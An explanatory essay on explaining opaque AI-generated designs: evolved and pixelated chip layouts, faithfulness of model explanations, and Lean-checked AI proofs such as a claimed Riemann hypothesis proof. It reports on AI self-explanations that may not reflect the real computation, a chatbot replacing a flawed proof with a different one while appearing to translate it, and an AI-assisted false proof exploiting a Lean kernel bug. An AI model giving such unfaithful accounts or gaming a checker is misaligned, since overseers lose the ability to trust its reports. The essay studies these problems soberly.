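# Explaining AI-generated designs that people cannot follow, and how far explanations of complex models can be trusted

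## What it means to follow a design and to explain one

Computer programs now produce circuits, mathematical proofs, software and plans that work even though no one can explain why. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce fluent explanations of their own answers, but these explanations may not match what led to the answers. Research on explaining AI systems covers both how to turn a machine's product into something people can follow and how to tell whether an explanation of a machine's output is true.

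Some radio chips from the University of Southern California are an example of a product that people cannot follow. Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student there, and the engineering professor Hossein Hashemi use a program that divides a chip's layout into a grid of tiny pixels, stacked in up to seven layers of metal. Starting from a simple shape such as a spiral, the program adds or removes metal at random, simulates the altered circuit, and keeps the change if performance improves. The finished layout looks like a QR code. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) reports that a commercial foundry has manufactured the chips, and that they are smaller and perform better than conventional designs. Chenna said that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed such chips in the traditional way for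 nearly thirty years, cannot explain it either.

### Three questions about a design

A *design* is any object that a system produces to meet a goal, such as a circuit, a proof, a program or a plan. Its *specification* states precisely what it must do, and *verification* means establishing that it does so, with or without understanding it. An *opaque design* is one that people can show to work although nobody can say why it works. Whether a design works, why it works, and why the system produced it rather than another are three separate questions.

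Suppose a program plans the day's route for a delivery van with forty stops. The specification might be that the van reaches every customer within the promised hour and returns by six. A dispatcher can verify a proposed route by adding up the driving times, without knowing why it works. The route might work because of a fact about the town, such as the bridge filling up at eight, if the van crosses the river only once and does so before then. Explaining why the program produced that route requires facts about the program itself. It might have started with yesterday's route and swapped pairs of stops for as long as swapping saved time, or it might have been trained to imitate past drivers.

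Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A programmer with a log of every swap can say exactly how the planner arrived at the route and never notice the bridge. A traffic engineer may notice the bridge immediately without having seen the program. If the route fails the dispatcher's check, there is no success to explain, but the firm will still want to know why the planner produced it.

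Now suppose the planner also prints "This route avoids the school traffic." The route may well avoid it, but if the planner has no data about schools, that can't be why it chose the route. A reader could confirm the statement on a map without learning anything about how the planner chose the route.

Simulation and manufactured samples show whether the Californian chips work. It is also clear why the program produced a given layout, because it kept each change only if the change raised the simulated performance. But Chenna and Hashemi lack an electrical explanation for why that arrangement of metal performs so well, and the rule that generated it does not contain one.

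### How the outputs and the explanations arise

Chenna's program uses *search by optimisation*. It generates candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. Such a search needs no examples to learn from, which suits a problem where a single component has about 10 to the power of 324 possible layouts. The procedure is short and readable even when the design it produces is hard to follow.

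A *trained model* is harder to read because the procedure itself is obscure. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, or many billions in the largest models. Training typically starts with the numbers set more or less at random, compares the model's output on an example with the desired output, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the outputs are good. Nobody chose the numbers individually and none of them is labelled, so a person could not work out from a complete printout why the model turned down a loan. Engineers can also put a trained model inside a search to score the candidates quickly, as Karahan, Liu and colleagues did in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design...* (2024) for radio chips at Princeton.

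A *language model* is a trained model that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on all the text so far. Many current language models write out reasoning before the final answer, and this text is called the *chain of thought*. It can influence the answer because the model continues from it. But it may not, because the model's internal state may already favour one answer before the reasoning begins, and the reasoning may only lead up to that answer.

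People who want to know why a model gave some output often turn to a *post-hoc explanation*, an account made after the output by a method or model that need not have helped produce it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts such accounts with knowledge of how the model works. Post-hoc explanations include maps of the parts of an image that most affected the output, lists of similar past cases, and explanations in words. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to put the strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Nothing in that setup ensures that the words describe how the first model chose its actions, and Lipton warns that they may not do so faithfully, however plausible they sound.

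A *self-explanation* is an account that a model gives of its own output, either in its chain of thought or when asked afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) questions whether an explanation is more trustworthy because it comes from the same model as the answer. It argues that a language model generates both by the same process, without any information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. This is a reason not to presume that self-explanations are accurate, but only experiments can show whether they are. Lipton notes that people, too, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

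### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing software, defines an explanation's *plausibility* as how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output.

Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, because plausibility is how convincing they find the text. It therefore varies with the reader. A layperson may accept a diagnosis full of technical terms, while a doctor, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, would recognise its flawed reasoning. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone, because it depends on how accurately the text describes a computation they cannot see there.

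Two banks' models might both refuse a loan to the same applicant and print the same reason, "debt too high for income". One model relies on the ratio of debt to income, while the other relies on the applicant's postcode, which is correlated with debt in that bank's records. Because the printed reasons are identical, reading them can't show which one is faithful to its model. Someone would have to examine the models, for instance by resubmitting the application with a different postcode.

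Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood a model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also reject grading explanations against reasons that humans have written for the same case. That comparison measures how well an explanation matches the reasons a sensible person would have used, but an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes.

If people do better work with an explanation than without it, that doesn't show that the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly determined its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing, rely on those outputs, and make fewer errors,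 even though the highlights contain no information about how the system reached its output.

The harm comes when someone assumes that a plausible explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model actually reached it. That belief has legal consequences, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. Lipton had already warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. He compares them to admissions offices that cite "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that were in fact discriminatory.

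Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly because nobody observes a model's decision process directly. Their measures rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary by task and model. One common assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified in existing tests, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Identical reasoning does lead to identical predictions, so an explanation is wrong in some respect if it implies outputs that differ from the model's real ones. The converse is not true in general, since two sorting programs can return the same list for every input by quite different procedures. Matching outputs therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Mismatches also need careful interpretation with language models, which can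 give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, rather than demand a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is an approximation and leaves things out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They would rather have researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular task or kind of input.

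### Simulatability and legibility

One graded measure relies on prediction. *Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. (Lipton uses the word in an older sense, for a model so simple that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time.)

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and personal records by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the "forward" test, participants studied sixteen inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same sixteen examples with explanations and predicted again. Any gain in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped. In the "counterfactual" test, participants saw an input,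 the model's output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

Across both tests, one method raised accuracy on the income records by about eleven percentage points. No other method clearly improved accuracy on the records, and no method did on the reviews. The margins of error were around nine points or more, so the tests could have missed modest benefits. Participants also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's behaviour, and their ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them. This is some direct evidence that a reader's approval of an explanation is a poor guide to how useful it is, even to that reader.

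More recent work, such as *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026; XAI stands for explainable AI), uses a language model as the predictor, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the measure to language models' self-explanations. Good prediction is evidence of faithfulness only where rival explanations predict different things. "Debt too high for income" accurately predicts the postcode model's refusals while debt and postcode go together, but it wrongly predicts a refusal for a heavily indebted applicant from a prosperous street.

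*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow and check a piece of reasoning. A record of every multiplication inside a neural network would be completely faithful, but nobody could use it. Even models known for being easy to understand can become less legible as they grow. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Legible reasoning can be wrong, but unlike a merely convincing text, it gives readers a fair chance of finding the mistake.

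### What an explanation is for

Lipton observes that if trusting a model means only being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without any explanation. People ask for explanations when the score they can measure leaves out something they care about.

One such thing is how a design will behave in new conditions. Engineers who know why an amplifier's layout works can predict roughly how heat or a thinner metal layer will affect it. Without that knowledge, they have to simulate or measure each condition separately, and they learn nothing about conditions they did not think of.

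Explanations can also reveal faults that a model's score conceals. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Had a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Yet using this pattern would have improved the model's score on past records. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have alerted a doctor, whereas an unfaithful one listing age and blood pressure would have looked more sensible and hidden the fault. Explanations can help or mislead any *overseer*, meaning the person or system that must judge an AI system's output before anyone uses or rewards it, in the same way.

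Explanations also help people change a design. An engineer who understands a circuit can move it to another frequency by adjusting the parts that matter. Someone who doesn't understand it can rerun the search with a new specification, which may take little effort, but cannot tell which features of the old layout were essential and which were accidents of the search. To adapt the circuit, the engineer needs to know why it works, and even a perfectly faithful history of how the program arrived at it would be little help.

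The opposite holds for responsibility, because someone who contests a decision wants to know what it actually rested on. Lipton, discussing European rules on automated decisions, concludes that a useful explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false and offer some way to challenge them and have the decision changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues list auditing, debugging and accountability among the uses of self-explanations. They also propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, yet hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That requirement seems too strict for some cases. If a model lists clinical evidence for a diagnosis, a doctor can check the evidence in the patient, whatever led the model to list it. But if a refused applicant asks whether her postcode counted against her, an argument that would have justified the refusal anyway does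 not answer her question.

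## Why optimised designs can work without anyone knowing why

People can usually explain a circuit that a person designed, because the designer needed an explanation to build it. As Adrian Thompson (1997) describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, an engineer designing a circuit on paper without simplifying anything would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, at every stage of the work. Nobody can do that, so engineers divide the system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and use the finished parts as building blocks for something larger. Each part then has a name and a function, and an explanation of the whole circuit is mostly a list of these functions and the connections between parts.

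An optimiser keeps any change that raises the score, whatever physical effect caused the improvement. Two strips of metal that an engineer would have kept apart may influence each other, and one strip may contribute to several functions at once. Unless the score rewards separate parts, nothing steers the search towards a design that has them.

### A tone detector evolved on a chip

Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells take their functions and wiring from settings in memory. The task is easy with a clock or an external timing component, but he allowed neither. The circuit had only 100 cells. Each responded within nanoseconds, while the tones' periods were around a hundred thousand times longer. Many people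 thought the task was impossible under these constraints.

His search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It started with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a complete configuration of the 100 cells. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring filled the other 49 places. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to be parents, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 random bit changes. Five thousand generations took two to three weeks.

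The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220 the best one was more or less copying its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output was clean. In between, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were logic gates, but the circuit relied instead on how their transistors behave at voltages between logic 0 and logic 1, which digital designers take care to avoid.

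Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wires back from the output and found that only about half of the cells had any path to it. A program then froze cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each freeze that did no harm. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of these badly damaged the circuit's performance even though no other cell received its output. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

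The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the search, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the population of circuits to another corner of the same chip, the previous best scored about 7% lower. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The search had selected circuits for how well they worked on one part of the chip at those temperatures, and nobody understood the circuit well enough to predict how it would behave under other conditions.

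### Radio chips designed with a neural network

Modern searches for radio-chip designs mostly run in simulation. They usually design the patterned metal that filters, combines or passes on signals between transistors. An engineer would normally start from a known shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions, but Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton lets a program choose almost any flat pattern. Simulating the electromagnetic behaviour of each pattern takes too long for a search that needs to try a great many.

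*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), an earlier paper from the group, avoids this by running the search on a neural network's predictions. The network learns to predict a pattern's scattering parameters, which give the strength and timing of the signal leaving each port when a signal enters any other. The group tested this by designing the output section of an amplifier meant to cover 30 to 100 GHz. The amplifier they built delivered roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts between 30 and 94 GHz, and turned 16% to 24.7% of the supplied power into added signal power.

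Karahan and colleagues took the approach further in their 2024 paper. A news report, *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, says a design 300 micrometres square takes about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. Other groups now use the same combination, including Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026). Their paper, *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner*, uses a genetic algorithm to search a neural network's predictions when designing a type of amplifier that has to stay efficient below full power. Sengupta's group has since moved to producing layouts directly with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, according to *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026).

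Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the Princeton designs did not work. Princeton's own announcement, reprinted by Wireless Design Online as *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), is milder, mentioning faulty arrangements and quoting Sengupta on "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". Neither gives a failure rate, so it is hard to say how much correction the successful chips needed.

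The method can be expected to produce some failures. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization and Latent Space* (2026) points out that a predictor's accuracy is limited by how well its training data represent the shapes the search meets. A search that favours high predicted scores will therefore also favour shapes that the predictor overrates. The paper also notes that arbitrary pixel changes can break connections or violate a factory's manufacturing rules. Engineers can catch both kinds of fault by simulating the layout properly and checking it against the rules.

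### Radio chips designed without one

It would be natural to blame the neural network for the opacity of the Princeton designs. But the Southern California program uses no neural network, and its designs are just as hard to explain. Chenna and Hashemi (2025), in *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, give the complete goal for one component, a power combiner that merges the outputs of two amplifiers:

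$$B^{*} = \arg\max_{B}\ \min_{20 \le f \le 120\ \text{GHz}} |S_{21}(f; B)|$$

Here $B$ is the layout, written as an array of ones (metal) and zeros (no metal), and $|S_{21}|$ measures how much signal gets through at frequency $f$. The program looks for the layout that lets the most signal through at its worst frequency. The formula has no term for parts or for anything else an engineer might want, such as isolation between the two amplifiers, and the finished combiners' isolation falls short over part of the frequency range.

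The layout has three layers of metal and two layers of vertical connections between them, which allow 13 valid fillings at each position in the grid. The program had to fill 88 positions, because the other half of the layout is a mirror image. There are therefore $13^{88}$ possible layouts, or about $10^{98}$. In each round, the program tried six variants of the current best layout, each with up to nine random changes. It reached a good combiner after only 250 to 500 simulations, which took six to ten hours.

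In simulation, the combiners had lower losses, wider bandwidth and smaller area than the published designs Chenna and Hashemi compared them with. They also had a set of filters manufactured, and the measurements closely matched the simulations. The filters did not outperform the best conventional ones, though the researchers had not tried to maximise performance. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that complete amplifiers made by the method reached more than 30% peak efficiency on less than 0.08 square millimetres of chip.

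Chenna told Gruet that generating training data for such multilayer designs would take several decades. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for at least some of them, because *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) lists 3.5 million training examples for a multilayer generative model.

### What is missing from the explanation

The physics of the radio chips is understood. A simulator applies the equations of electromagnetism to the layout to predict what the chip will do, and the filter measurements support its predictions. It can also predict the effect of a change, such as removing a particular pixel. Chenna and Hashemi expect small manufacturing errors to matter little, because the pixels are several micrometres wide and the errors are tens of nanometres. Thompson knew less about his circuit, because he tested it only on the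 real chip and could not explain how the unconnected cells affected it.

For the radio chips, engineers have no short rule connecting the shape of a pixelated combiner to its performance. With a spiral, by contrast, they know that adding turns increases its inductance, and can use this to sketch the next component before simulating anything.

### Whether people "cannot" understand these designs

Sengupta said of the Princeton structures that "humans cannot really understand them". Part of the argument in Princeton's announcement is that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, and that no person could understand that level of complexity. This explains why nobody can examine all the options, but it is little evidence that nobody can understand one of them. A line of seventy letters and spaces is one of about $10^{100}$ possible lines, more than the number of possible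 combiners, and people read such lines easily.

The researchers in California are more careful. Hashemi and Chenna both limited their admissions to the present, Hashemi with the words "at this time". Their paper does say that the layouts' operating principles "cannot easily be comprehended", and presents this as protection against counterfeiters, who would be unable to alter a copied layout to disguise it. But the paper reports no test in which engineers tried to work out a layout and failed. In a similar, more recent case, researchers called their computer-generated designs for tiny optical components "beyond human intuition", according to Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*. People may well not have arrived at these designs by intuition, but someone might still be able to explain them afterwards.

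Live Science notes that engineers often cannot fully understand what happens inside a conventional wireless chip either, and that they optimise it by trial and error.

Some of these designs may be partly explainable. Chenna and Hashemi titled a paper on one of their amplifiers *A Nonintuitively Frequency-Staggered Wideband mm-Wave Low-Noise Amplifier* (2026). Staggering is a familiar technique in which each stage of an amplifier favours a different frequency, so that together the stages cover a wide band. The title suggests that they recognised this principle in the design, even though Gruet reports that its individual stages look wrong by textbook standards. Two of their pixelated filters also began as a pair of simpler filters joined end to end, a conventional way to get a broader band from two filters with different centre frequencies. That may explain part of how the finished filters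 work, if the optimisation preserved the arrangement.

### Designs that may have no short explanation

Even a determined effort to explain a design might fail, because some things have no short description. A million repetitions of "01" can be described in a few words, but a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly *incompressible*, meaning that it has no description much shorter than itself. Most strings are incompressible, because there are $2^{n}$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ descriptions shorter than $n-10$ bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than ten bits. From this we can conclude that designs without short descriptions are possible, but not that any particular chip is one, because the counting applies to strings picked at random and an optimiser picks designs for their performance.

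To help an engineer understand the combiner, a short description also has to let them work out *how well the layout performs* without redoing the simulation. Specifying one of the $13^{88}$ combiners takes only about 326 bits, roughly the space of 41 letters in a computer file. Someone with the search program and the simulator could use even fewer bits, by noting the starting layout and the number that set off the program's random choices. Neither description lets the engineer work out the performance without a simulation. If the performance comes from hundreds of small interactions with no pattern among them, an accurate account has to include them all and ends up about as long as the simulation.

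One result gives some hope that this is not so. Chenna and Hashemi ran their program twice from the same starting filter with the same goal, and got two different layouts with nearly identical measured performance. Many details of each layout must therefore be accidents of the search, and an explanation could leave them out and concentrate on what the two have in common. What they have in common might still be complicated. (Searching among short programs instead of raw shapes would avoid some of the difficulty, because the result would at least have a short description.)

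Engineers could also find out which parts of a combiner matter, as Thompson did for his tone detector. Replacing the filling at each of the 88 positions with each of the 12 alternatives, one position at a time, would take 1,056 simulations, or about a day at the speed that Chenna and Hashemi report. Doing the same for every pair of positions would take more than 550,000 simulations and nearly a year and a half. Engineers could therefore quickly learn which pixels matter on their own, but the explanation may well lie in how the pixels work together, which would take much longer to learn.

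Even if such efforts failed, there could still be a pattern to find. No program can work out the length of the shortest description for every object, and a pattern can go unnoticed for a long time. The digits of pi, for example, pass ordinary tests of randomness, yet a short program generates them. The evidence on the radio chips supports Hashemi's "at this time" much better than Sengupta's "cannot".

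## What a machine check of an unread proof or design establishes

Engineers can find out whether a chip works by measuring it, even if they don't understand it. For a long time, mathematicians could find out whether a proof was right only by following it. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if nobody has read the proof.

### How a proof assistant works

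Proofs in journals leave many small steps to the reader. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps to check by hand. Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, dates from 2013. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

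A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof of it. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) begins with the theorem "2 = 2" and first puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. This word lets an author postpone the proof. It works for any statement, including false ones, so a theorem that relies on "sorry" remains unproved.

People rarely write out every logical step of a proof themselves. They use programs that search for the steps, or have a language model write them, and either may have many faults. A small program called the *kernel* protects the result from these faults by checking the finished proof. It applies only the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The check is the same whether a person or a machine found the proof, and whether or not anybody understands it.

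Every proof also rests on axioms, statements taken without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and for ordinary mathematics there are at most three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and the third treats equivalent objects as one. A "sorry" appears on this list as an extra axiom, even if it is deep in a large library. If the foundations were inconsistent, a false theorem could pass the check. But Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a version of this logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets, so a contradiction in that version would also be a contradiction in the set theory and would affect far more than Lean.

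### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on one line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

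Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only the Lean code, with no paper, and that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the code at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line every five seconds, forty hours a week, would take more than eleven years.

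How carefully to check a Lean proof depends on where it came from. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes proofs written by the reader, by someone the reader trusts, and by someone trying to trick the reader. It is sensible to prepare for the last case when checking a huge AI-generated proof. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any such proof.

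**Does the formal statement match the intended one?** Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem would do more harm, because Lean could then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

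Mismatches are common enough to matter. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard estimates that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Other statements are too long to check easily. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong entry in a complete list would often make the theorem false, but a successful proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

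The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported it sixteen months before the proof appeared. In ordinary notation it reads:

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for all } n \in \mathbb{N},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

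The values $-2, -4, -6$ and so on are the trivial zeros. The point $s = 1$ must be excluded separately because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. Specialists had vetted this statement, which is only a few lines long and can be read by anyone with some training. Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that those formal statements come from the release itself, so they deserve a closer look. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why they match the usual ones.

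**Does the code compile?** Compiling runs the whole library through Lean, which can require a very large machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

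**Does the code prove that statement?** A library can contain a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" that is about something else, for instance because a file has altered a definition. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and using only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

A false proof can pass the check by exploiting a fault in the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported the bug. Lean's developers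 had a fix within an hour of his report.

One remedy is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, in the hope that they do not share a bug. They might still share a flaw in Lean's logic. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. This assurance is conditional because it assumes set theory. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

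Lean's kernel accepted the Riemann proof, and so did con-leche and several other independent checkers. Sutherland's run of con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the finished proof, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour and expressed "full confidence" that it is correct.

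The theorem is therefore true, on evidence at least as good as that for any long proof people have read. People read the short statement and programs checked the rest, so nobody had to understand why the theorem is true, and the ideas that explain it remained in the code.

### A checked proof beside an unchecked explanation

Alpöge released no written proof, so nobody could mistake the Lean check for a check of one. OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, includes both a paper and a Lean proof. The paper argues in ordinary mathematical language that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time. Lean checks only the Lean proof, but a reader could easily conclude that it had checked the paper too.

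Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why that doesn't follow, starting with a school-level example. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

They gave a chatbot a deliberately bad proof of it. The bad proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asserts that both factors are nonnegative when $x \ge -1$. Setting $x = 0$ exposes both mistakes. The polynomial equals 1 there, the supposed factorisation equals $-1$, and the factor $x - 1$ is negative. The correct factorisation is

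$$p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1),$$

where the square can never be negative and $x + 1$ is nonnegative on the stated range. Bastounis and his colleagues asked the chatbot to write *their* argument in Lean. It found the right factorisation, proved the theorem with that, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who then put "checked in Lean" beside the original argument would be right about the theorem and wrong about the argument.

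This happens because the AI system usually translates a written proof by drafting a Lean proof, running the checker, and revising the draft until the checker accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the loop can end only when the system finds a different argument.

The same researchers then compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth function $F$ on a torus, which amounts to a pattern that repeats in two directions. Let $N$ be differentiation along a fixed slanted direction, and let $N^{-1}F$ be the function whose derivative in that direction is $F$. The lemma bounds the size of $N^{-1}F$ and its first $m$ derivatives by the size of $F$ and some of its derivatives. The versions in the paper and the code are:

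$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The difference comes from how each proof makes an infinite sum converge. Both split $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies the strength of a wave by up to about $|k|^m$, and undoing $N$ can cost one more factor of $|k|$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its own waves shrink like $|k|^{-(m+4)}$, which leaves terms of about

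$$|k|^{m} \cdot |k| \cdot |k|^{-(m+4)} = |k|^{-3}.$$

In two dimensions, such terms have a finite sum whenever the exponent is below $-2$, so by this count four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result that requires terms of about $|k|^{-4}$, so it needs a fifth. Its bound is weaker because it may depend on one more derivative of $F$.

This gap looks harmless because $F$ is smooth, so it has all the derivatives that either version requires, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker bound. But Lean has not checked the bound printed in the paper. The paper and the code differ more in a second passage, where the paper bounds the effect of pressure by citing a published theorem. The code uses a different argument that avoids this theorem, and the resulting estimate is hard to compare with the paper's.

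Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They recommend that the written proof go through the same peer review as any other. The written proof explains why the theorem is true, but the code gives that explanation less support than it appears to. Unlike an explanation of why a model refused a loan, though, the written proof can be correct without matching what the machine did, because a theorem can have several good proofs. A mathematician can check the written proof line by line without opening the Lean files.

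They also have a theoretical result that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation into Lean exists. One difficulty is that a text may refer to something that doesn't exist. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest $n$ for which some equation has no solution, but the equation has a solution for every $n$. A standard Lean function for "the smallest" returns 0 when there is none. A translation that uses this function will compile and will prove facts about 0, even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

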